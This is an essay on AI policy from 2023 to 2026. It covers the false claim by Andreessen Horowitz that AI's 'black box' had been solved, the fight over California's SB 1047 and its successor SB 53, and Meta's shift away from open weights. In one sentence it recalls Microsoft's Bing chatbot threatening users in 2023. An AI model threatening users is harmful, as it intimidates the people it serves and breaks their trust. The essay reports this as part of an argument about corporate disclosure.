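Anthropic applied the same method to one of its commercial models in May 2024 and extracted millions of features. Its researchers wrote that it was unclear whether their measures captured what they really cared about. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in the same year Leo Gao, who had done pioneering interpretability work at OpenAI, thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". They write that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar admission in 2024, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025.

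A demonstration from December 2024 illustrates what the field could and couldn't do. Language models of the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded what kinds of text activated each part of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. They asked the model which number was bigger and looked at the parts that became most active. Some of those had previously responded to the attacks of 11 September, to dates or to Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed activity in the parts associated with dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

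Yudkowsky applauded the work but pointed out that finding the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial. Here it took a team of specialists to explain one wrong answer to one question. He and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the effort to make AI more capable, and that it had made between 0.02% and 2% of the progress it needed. Both are pessimistic about nearly everything in AI, and the width of the range shows how little their guesses are based on measurement.

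A company head's admission of ignorance can serve the company's interests. Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The Black Box Myth* that AI companies profit from seeming mysterious. A product its own makers can't explain sounds more like a mind than a piece of software, and talk of unknowable machines draws attention away from things the companies could disclose today, such as their training data. He has a point about the marketing, but he agrees that the inner workings are opaque, and he thinks Amodei was speaking accurately when he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

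In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper that applied global workspace theory to language models. In this theory, which comes from psychology, the separate parts of a mind share a common store of information. Anthropic is still investigating the basic layout of its own models, so it evidently doesn't consider the "black box" solved.

The most hopeful news came in October 2026, three years after the firm told the president that the black box problem had been solved. The new claim was that individual neurons mostly do have a single meaning after all, and that researchers could feasibly label them one by one. If that holds up, the disappointment of earlier years was partly a mistake, and the task is much more manageable than specialists had believed. Zvi thought the first reactions made far too much of the claim, but he still called it excellent news, said that "the work can begin", and substantially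 lowered his estimate of the difficulty.

Andreessen Horowitz's claim was false, rather than merely early, because a problem that can be solved still has to be solved. Even if every neuron in Llama 2 had a simple meaning in 2023, no one had identified those meanings, and a legislator who relied on the firm's sentence would have believed that someone had.

### What the Lords did with the evidence

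The Lords committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and published its report on 2 February 2024. The first four chapters cite Andreessen Horowitz's evidence in seven footnotes, on subjects including the danger of ceding the lead to states with other values, the risks of a market dominated by closed models, and the cost of the computing power that academics need. None of the seven footnotes concerns interpretability, and the claim that the black box had been solved doesn't appear in the report's summary.

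The committee wrote close to the opposite of what the firm had told it on this subject, and didn't mention that a witness had said otherwise. Citing the charity Sense about Science, it explained that a model's working is called a "black box" because it is not always possible to trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and it noted that researchers were trying to improve this. It listed black-box processes among several reasons why nobody could tell how soon language models should enter high-stakes uses, though it thought some improvement within three years highly likely. It also concluded that Britain having its own language model could be very valuable "if challenges around reliability, ethics, security and interpretability can be resolved".

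The firm had much more success with its argument about competition. The committee quoted its warning that large AI businesses must not be able to set up a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. Others, including Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had told the committee much the same. The committee concluded that the danger of regulatory capture was "real and growing" and that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated.

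But the committee did not conclude that open release was safe. It worried that dangerous capabilities would spread uncontrollably through open models, asked the government for a rapid review of the security implications, and wanted to protect only "low-risk" open providers from stifling rules. It thought a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, was unlikely within three years, but it didn't rule one out. It called for mandatory safety tests on the most powerful models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The committee accepted the firm's argument about markets but not its argument about safety, which depended on the black box having been solved. The false claim therefore seems to have done little harm in the Lords.

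The committee wrote that the arguments over open and closed models were "shaped in part by stakeholders' particular interests", and that some organisations might have reasons for "emphasising or downplaying risk". It applied this unevenly. Its only source for the second remark was a newspaper article about how talk of apocalyptic risk helps business. It spent several paragraphs on the investments of Ian Hogarth, the entrepreneur who chaired the government's AI Safety Institute, though it found no suggestion that they had influenced policy. There is good reason to be stricter with someone who holds public office than with a witness. But when the committee quoted Andreessen Horowitz's cartel warning, it described the firm only as a venture capital firm, and didn't mention there that it backs companies whose value depends on the rules under discussion.

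### Concessions without a correction

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". He thought it was outside "the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, Lovely's 2024 article on the firm's lobbying in California, also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus".

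Nanda has a stake in the dispute, since Google keeps its best models closed and his team would have no purpose if the problem were solved. But the case against the claim doesn't depend on him, because two people with the opposite interests had conceded by the summer of 2024 that it was false. Carmack, who had signed the letter, said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true.

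The concessions seem to have gone no further. According to Lovely, Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline several months after retracting it, and neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment. The copy of his statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website contains the sentence without any note. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to tell the American or British government that the claim was wrong. A private letter might exist, but any such letter had no visible effect, and the firm would have had an interest in publishing it once journalists started calling the claim a lie.

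### Ignorance, carelessness or strategy

Lovely calls the claim a lie, but it is hard to establish that the people who made it knew at the time that it was false.

Ignorance might explain some of the people involved. Casado has a doctorate in computer science, but he made his name in networking, and someone with that background could have picked up a garbled version of the news from Anthropic. Ignorance can't explain LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He would surely have seen the error if he had read the sentence with any attention, so either he didn't read it that closely or he didn't think the error was worth objecting to.

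Some critics partly blame the researchers. They argue that headlines about "interpretable features" in large models encourage the public and governments to believe that interpretability has been solved, and that researchers should write defensively, with an eye to how lobbyists might use their words. Their example was Anthropic's announcement of May 2024, when Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability work, told The New York Times that the thing that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock, though many other challenges lay ahead. But that was six months after the letter to Biden, so it can't have misled the people who wrote the letter. Olah had also been optimistic in October 2023, when he described the remaining difficulty as mainly one of engineering, though a hard one. A careless reader could have taken that to mean "solved", but only by overlooking that the researchers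 had studied a toy model. The publicity may explain where the idea came from, but not why nobody checked it, since the firm had invested in OpenAI and could simply have phoned an expert.

Careless drafting explains more. Carmack admitted that he had been careless, and the firm evidently didn't read its submissions closely, since it sent the House of Lords a sentence about American leadership. But somebody reworded the black box claim between the letter to Biden and Casado's statement. "Resolved this issue" became "solved this problem", and a "logic" that wasn't "transparent" became "reasoning" that wasn't "explainable". Whoever did this had the claim in front of them and changed nearly all of its wording but kept its meaning. It may have been a staff member only polishing the style, and Casado may have signed the result as casually as Carmack signed the letter. Even so, the changes make it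 harder to attribute the claim to carelessness alone.

The firm explicitly used "black box" to mean the logic behind a model's conclusions, which open weights alone do not explain. A defender of the firm might also say that critics have read the phrase too narrowly, since Salvaggio recalls that campaigners once used it for secrecy about data and algorithms, for example when a bank used software to decide on loans. Open release does reduce that kind of secrecy, but it would not have settled the campaigners' complaint, because a developer can publish a model's weights and keep the training data secret.

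Some evidence suggests that the claim was a deliberate strategy. The argument needed it, and the people who received it couldn't easily test it. Casado then conceded the point to researchers online but, as far as anyone knows, not to the senators, and telling different audiences different things is one sign of strategic speech. However, a calculating lobbyist would be unlikely to choose a falsehood that thousands of specialists could spot at once, or to publish it on social media where they would see it. He could have written that researchers were making rapid progress, which was true and would have served almost as well.

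Probably nobody involved cared very much whether the sentence was true, and Carmack more or less said so. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished this attitude from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. The firm's stake probably did make a difference, though a less dramatic one than Lovely's charge suggests, because people are less likely to check a sentence that helps their case. If a draft to the president had included the claim that AI models would always be opaque, somebody at Andreessen Horowitz would surely have asked for the evidence.

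Carelessness is no excuse after Casado's concession, because he, at least, then knew that the claim was false and that he had made it to the Senate. Correcting it would have taken a short letter, caused some embarrassment and weakened the case for open release. Leaving it uncorrected had no consequences for the firm, because neither the Senate nor the Lords had a routine way of finding out that a witness had changed his mind.

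## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Anyone could check claims about California's Senate Bill 1047 by reading it, whereas few legislators could have tested the "black box" claim. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen Horowitz then tried to stop it in the Assembly. The firm launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. It also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely. Legislators kept amending the bill during the campaign, so a claim that was false in August might have been fair in May, and each claim has to be checked against the version of the bill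 that was current when it was made.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only two kinds of model. The first took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The second was made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if that took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

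Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

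The bill generally required developers to take "reasonable care", which Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called the default standard in common law. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation.

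The bill was originally stricter. It had no cost threshold and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Amendments on 5 June removed the performance test and added the $100 million cost threshold. The bill still required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury until legislators removed that clause in August. They also dropped a planned regulatory division, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, and left a nine-member board to approve changes to the computing thresholds.

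### Proof and prison

Midha (2024), a general partner at the firm, claimed in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* on 19 June that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. He called this an impossible standard.

His claim was false, though it would have been true two weeks earlier. Since 5 June the California Legislature's text of the bill had required "reasonable assurance", defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer had to give assurance that a model was harmless only if it wanted an exemption from most of the bill's duties. Without the exemption, it could still release a model with hazardous capabilities if its safeguards left no unreasonable risk.

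The wording before 5 June was much closer to what Midha described. To get the exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, even after other people had modified it. The bill set no limit on those modifications, and almost any model could become dangerous with enough further training, so an honest developer could hardly have excluded the possibility. Lovely was therefore wrong to write that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. The June amendments fixed this by no longer treating a model as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than a quarter of the original's computing power.

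In the same interview, Midha discussed the $100 million condition, which had entered the bill in the same set of amendments as the weaker standard. This suggests he was not working from an old copy of the bill.

According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, Y Combinator, which invests small sums in many new companies, said in a letter signed by more than 140 companies that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury requires a knowing lie, so a good-faith mistake about a model would not count.

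Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer replied to Wiener on 2 August in a letter that is the firm's most careful statement of its case. In it, a16z (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, though it said the legal test was willfulness. The firm argued that company officers would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as how large a harm a model might "reasonably cause", and could be prosecuted for leaving out an unlikely disaster. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless.

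Y Combinator's claim was false. The firm's more careful version was arguable, because people may be afraid to sign a sworn forecast even if a prosecutor would struggle to prove they had lied. Legislators removed the perjury clause later that month. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the same month, accurately described the clause as allowing imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities. But it also quoted the bill's fines in wording that legislators had removed on 5 June.

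### The shutdown rule and open release

Opponents called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch" and said it would end open release, because a developer can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. The objection was sound for the early text, which defined a shutdown as stopping the model and all its derivatives on every computer in the control "of a person", apparently any person. The AI Alliance, an industry group founded by IBM and Meta, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill did not explain how an open developer could comply.

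The June text limited the shutdown rule to computers held by the original developer or by a company that operated a large computing cluster. It also exempted models that people obtained under a standard licence without separate negotiation, and most open-weights licences are of this kind. Y Combinator was therefore wrong to suggest in late June that the rule could amount to a ban. Wiener said the bill had never been meant to cover copies outside the developer's control, but that he had amended it to make this "crystal clear".

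a16z disagreed in August. On its reading of the July version, the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so a developer had to be able to shut down the covered model itself wherever it was running. The final text attached those words to both. It also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, and if the July version did the same, a copy on a stranger's laptop was already outside the rule. The firm's reading was arguable for a few weeks and then became wrong.

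The real threat to open release came from a different part of the bill, which required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models would not cause critical harm. This mattered for open models because anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away. The bill's supporters explained in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a company could release weights if tests reasonably showed that the model lacked highly hazardous capabilities. So the bill would not have affected open models too weak to help with a biological weapon, but it might well have stopped the release of one that could help. Opponents were right that the bill could stop some open releases, but those were the releases it was meant to prevent, and few opponents argued that such a model should be free to download.

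### Whether start-ups would pay

a16z said the bill would burden start-ups, and Wiener replied that it did not cover them. Judging by the bill's thresholds, he was right about nearly every start-up in 2024. a16z argued that even early-stage companies "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors. That money also has to pay for salaries, failed experiments and service to customers, while the bill counted only the cost of computing power for one model. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

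The firm also counted the wrong models in its letter. It quoted the lower threshold of 3×10^25 operations, which applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and named three models above it: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. The companies had trained all three from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied. The firm predicted from this count and the growth of training compute that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

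Midha and the letter both argued that cheaper computing would soon bring small companies under the law. They compared it to old export controls on supercomputers, which would apply to a modern phone. Those controls measured only computing speed, but SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would rise with inflation. As computing gets cheaper, a given model costs less to train and is more likely to fall below that minimum. Midha's argument was a good one against the early performance test, under which a cheap model could be covered if it matched the best models of 2024, but that test had been removed by the time he published.

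a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning, because the version it quoted had no minimum cost. At the bill's own exchange rate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3×10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, which few small companies could pay in 2024 but more might once prices had fallen. The final text added the $10 million minimum. The firm went much too far when it said that anybody who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Neither the June version nor the final one put a developer's duties on somebody who made small changes to another company's model.

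Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, because many build products on large open models and Meta might have stopped releasing its best ones. This is probably the most defensible reason why 140 small companies opposed a bill that imposed no duties on them, although their letter emphasized the risk of jail more.

Y Combinator and a16z also disagreed about whom the law would reach. Y Combinator said that companies outside California would escape it. a16z objected that the bill mentioned no connection with California, so it might unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. It added that courts might apply such a law only within the state, in which case developers could avoid it by leaving. Wiener said the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, but its definition of a developer contains no such wording. A court would have had to decide the question, so a16z's point was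 arguable.

Wiener also made mistakes in his own favour. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text already allowed a suit for any violation, and the final text allowed penalties for an imminent threat even if no one had been hurt.

### What the errors suggest

Several of the false claims would have been true, or nearly true, of an earlier version of the bill. Members of Congress made another such claim in a letter to Newsom, saying that firms would have to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Lovely reports this as false, and in August it was, because the final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance, whereas an earlier version had required them to implement it.

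All these errors made the bill look harsher than it was, which could suggest bias, although legislators had mostly been softening the bill, so anyone who relied on an old copy would have erred in the same direction, whatever their interests. The failure to correct the errors is stronger evidence of bias. Wiener told both firms on 1 July which of their claims were wrong, and one firm's lawyer then dropped the claim about proof and described the perjury provision more carefully. But according to Lovely, the shutdown claim was still a crucial part of the wider campaign in late August. The lawyer's more careful version went to a senator who knew the bill, while the website and podcast were for people who mostly didn't.

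Mistakes also spread from one respectable person to another. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, cited Li and the members of Congress when she opposed the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in a letter that, according to Lovely, made few arguments of its own. A governor who counted these as separate judgements would have overestimated the case against the bill.

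### Better objections

Lovely thought there was a reasonable case against the bill and named the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics who had made one in good faith. Some of this criticism seems to have changed the bill. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, told Ball that a later version of the bill appeared to meet all his concerns, possibly because of what he had written.

The most basic objection was that the law should punish misuse and leave the development of models alone. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition that described itself as ideologically diverse, credited the bill's supporters with good-faith amendments but said no amendment could fix the bill's focus on development. Midha likewise wanted "zero liability at the model layer", and compared the bill to making a carmaker pay for every accident in a car that its owner had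 modified. The comparison exaggerates, since the bill required only reasonable care, and carmakers must also consider foreseeable misuse. Still, this is an honest disagreement about who should carry the risk. One reason to put some of it on the developer is that only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

a16z also pointed out that no standard tests of AI safety existed, so neither developers nor auditors could be sure what would count as compliance. This was sound in 2024, and sloppy drafting made it worse. The final definition of a derivative, read literally, covered fine-tuning that used little computing power but cost more than $10 million, and left out the cheap fine-tuning that most people do. The drafters presumably meant the opposite. The bill's defenders could answer that courts apply "reasonable care" to new technologies all the time, and that standards tend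 to appear once a law creates demand for them. But the first few developers would have borne the uncertainty.

The House Science Committee Democrats argued that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulator and protect their own power. The bill's final text partly addressed this concern by barring anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from the new board. In a separate letter to Wiener, the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, warned that companies might withhold models from Californians in return for little public benefit (Lofgren, 2024). Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union. A letter published by Mozilla (2024) acknowledged that safety was a shared responsibility but called for the law to divide it in proportion to what each party did.

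### Interests that readers did not see

Li's article in Fortune didn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, World Labs, which investors already valued at $1 billion. She may well have believed what she wrote, and she had academic reasons to care about open models. But most readers would accept an expert's claim about the kill switch without looking up the bill, so they needed to know about the investment.

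Li and sixteen others also wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the seventeen, including Li, had for-profit affiliations that the 2024 article did not disclose. The other four were Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and three company co-founders, Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl).

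In October 2024 the lead author, Rishi Bommasani, and his co-authors added a note to the article saying that "several" of them had affiliations they had not listed, and that the article expressed only their personal views. The note didn't name those authors or the companies they worked with. It is the closest thing to a public reply, although Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them. Casper and colleagues call the industry ties "conveniently hidden", which is harsh, since anyone in the field would have known where Pineau worked. But the article was for legislators, who might not have known. The other twelve authors signed the same text, apparently without such ties, so the argument also appeals to people who have no company to protect.

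Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who supported SB 1047 and helped shape it, also had a possible financial interest in the bill. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained from mandatory audits. When critics raised this in July 2024, he said he would give up his shares. Doing so removed the financial motive, which disclosure alone would not have done, but it didn't settle whether the audits were a good idea.

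Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with the demand for evidence. They argue that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used such demands to deny risks and delay rules, and that the evidence about AI is also biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A technology can also work well for years before its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine flights.

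They then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to require reports now, because reports supply the missing evidence. This seems right, and it is a good answer to Casado, who wrote in December 2024 that new rules should wait until researchers understood AI's marginal risks, the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. That wait could be very long if companies hold the evidence and don't have to share it.

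However, this argument supports only SB 1047's process rules, which covered audits, protocols and incident reports. It doesn't support the bill's substantive ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Casper and colleagues also set quotations about AI beside similar ones from opponents of action on tobacco and climate, and invite readers to guess which is which. The comparison shows that the rhetoric is the same, but people who need more evidence can ask for it in the same words as people who are stalling.

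### Positions and stakes

Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" that would favour large technology companies. If so, most of those companies failed to notice.

| Who | Position | What the bill would have meant for them |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Possible costs for some of the nearly 100 AI developers in its funds |
| Y Combinator | Against | No duties for most of its start-ups, but perhaps fewer open models to build on |
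| Meta | Against | Legal duties, and a possible bar on giving away its strongest models |
| Google and OpenAI | Against | Legal duties, which their rivals would share |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Legal duties, many of which it already met voluntarily |
| Elon Musk | For | Legal duties for his company xAI |
| Over 100 researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic | For | Legal duties for their employers |

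The firm's lawyer wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor" had objected to the bill or expressed concern. He meant this as an argument against the bill, but it is also evidence against the theory that large developers wanted the bill to protect them from competition. The companies' opposition is what one would expect from businesses facing new costs.

Musk is the clearest exception. xAI was trying to build frontier models and would have had to comply. He had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, and his view did not change when he acquired this stake. As a company trying to catch up, xAI could have gained if the leaders had to slow down, but it would have faced the same rules as soon as it caught up.

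Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. In July it asked legislators to drop the planned regulator and focus enforcement on companies whose failures led to actual harm. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is consistent with a company that took the risk seriously but also wanted a law that was cheaper to comply with. Anthropic already did much of the required testing, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a careless rival.

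The researchers who supported the bill had access to much the same evidence as their employers and had a financial interest in the same companies. Their support is good evidence that working for an AI company does not force anyone to dismiss the risk. We can't infer from it what most of their colleagues thought, because those who didn't sign stayed silent.

### The veto, and SB 53

The Assembly and the Senate passed the final bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, though he did not dismiss the risks. In a passage quoted in a later California Assembly analysis, he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that safety protocols must be adopted. He objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He also worried that a law covering only the largest models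 would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This was nearly the opposite of the fear that the bill would cover small developers.

Newsom then set up a working group to recommend a better approach and made Li one of its three leaders. Wiener drew on its work for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Wiener kept the process rules and gave up the substantive ones, to use Casper and colleagues' terms. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown rule, no mandatory audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

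Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, spoke favourably of the new law after Newsom signed it, although OpenAI had pressed for federal rules instead. This may show that their objections to the first bill were sincere, or only that the second would cost them much less. Andreessen Horowitz gave the law some credit for considering start-ups but still objected to a state regulating how developers build AI. The firm had made the same objection in 2024 and kept to it after legislators removed the perjury clause, the shutdown rule and most of the other things it had complained about.

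## Meta's position on open weights before and after its business changed

In 2024 Meta fought SB 1047, a bill that might have stopped it from giving away its strongest models. By April 2026 it was selling its best models instead of giving them away. This change makes Meta a better test than Andreessen Horowitz of whether a company's stated view of AI risk changes with its commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz's interests stayed much the same over those years, so we can learn little from the consistency of its views.

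### The 2024 letter

Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. That July it let anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission. On 23 July 2024 it released Llama 3.1-405B, its best model at the time, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and controlling shareholder, published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward".

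Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them for accidental faults, as Casado had also argued. He thought deliberate misuse could be countered because, if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can run them on far more computing power than a criminal can. They can then "check bad actors with less compute", as Time quoted him. This is plausible for fraud, where a defender with more machines can inspect more messages. It is less plausible for biological weapons, and Andreessen's reliance on defence had the same weakness. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also pointed out to Time that not all large actors are benevolent.

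Zuckerberg also wrote frankly about the finances. He said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue the way it would for companies that did sell access.

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a recent quarter according to PPC Land, a trade site. It needed good models for its own apps and would have had to train them whether or not it shared them. Sharing them lost it few sales, and outside programmers improved the tools that Meta's engineers used. It also kept Meta from depending on another company's model the way its apps depend on Apple's phones, and it made it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices for something that Meta offered free. Business strategists call this commoditising the complement, because a company gains when the goods it needs alongside its own product become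 cheap. Doubters said at the time that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024).

None of this made the safety argument wrong, and Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. In April 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models if they changed qualitatively and releasing them no longer seemed responsible. He gave that safety reason a few months before his letter implied a commercial one, and by 2026 he had grounds to cite either.

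### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Critics accused the company of training it on questions from standard tests, which Meta denied. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) later described the reaction to the Llama family as middling. Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI division. He hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, through a $14 billion deal with that company, and put him in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

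In a memo published on 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that AI more capable than people was now in sight and that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would therefore have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

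Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that Zuckerberg played down the change on a call with investors the same day. He repeated the safety concern, but he also said that some models had grown too large for most outsiders to run, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. He had left this second reason out of the memo. Telling investors about competitors and the public about safety looks a little strategic, but the call was public, and Meta could have had both reasons.

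Meta announced Muse Spark, the new group's first model, on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. The model ran in Meta's own assistant, and a few chosen partners could try it through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to Meta's servers. Fortune (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, since ordinary developers couldn't buy access. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta cited safety as its reason for withholding the weights and said it hoped to open future versions.

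Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published about three weeks after the launch, gives some support to the safety explanation. Meta's staff concluded that their safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Meta can block requests and watch for abuse there, but not once somebody has downloaded the weights. The conclusion therefore didn't cover open release, and a cautious company might reasonably have waited to release the weights.

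Meta was also preparing to sell access to its models. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, observed in the spring that the private trial put Meta in a position to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened its API to developers across the United States. Zuckerberg promised strong models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026).

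### A philosophy of open access

A month later Zuckerberg was campaigning for openness again. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters. Zuckerberg also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark, and published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*.

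He asked the US government to reduce restrictions on training data, which he said put American open models at a disadvantage to foreign ones. He also asked it to protect distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, and he opposed any policy that would slow American releases "even by a month". All of this would save Meta money or time. The company had also begun to fund political committees that back state candidates friendly to AI.

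In the essay, as in the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that safety depends on a balance of power. He said the courts would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He thought the same was true of cybersecurity and of AI itself, because many competing systems would keep one another in check. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

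Opposing lawyers balance each other because a trial has two sides and a judge. Biology has no such arrangement, and Zuckerberg was more hesitant about it. He called for "additional humility", proposed tighter control of dangerous materials, and said that if harmful cases appeared "we should adjust our strategy". Controlling materials is sensible, but waiting for harmful cases is a poor plan for open weights in particular, because by then the developer can't recall the model.

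He also argued that people won't adopt AI agents they can't trust, so by the time billions of people rely on them, developers will have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. But billions of people already rely on software with undiscovered security holes.

The essay took some AI risk seriously. Zuckerberg conceded that a self-improving AI might turn a small share of the world's computing power into more intelligence than everyone else had combined, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". His remedy, which is also Meta's investment plan, was for Meta and other companies committed to personal AI to build enough computing power to stay competitive while giving most of it to ordinary users.

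Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent one was whether anybody could control these systems. The journalist Alex Heath reported that Zuckerberg wanted to challenge the view that powerful models are inherently dangerous and must stay centralised. Even Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called him "annoyingly out of touch" but right about open source.

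### The test incident and the slowdown

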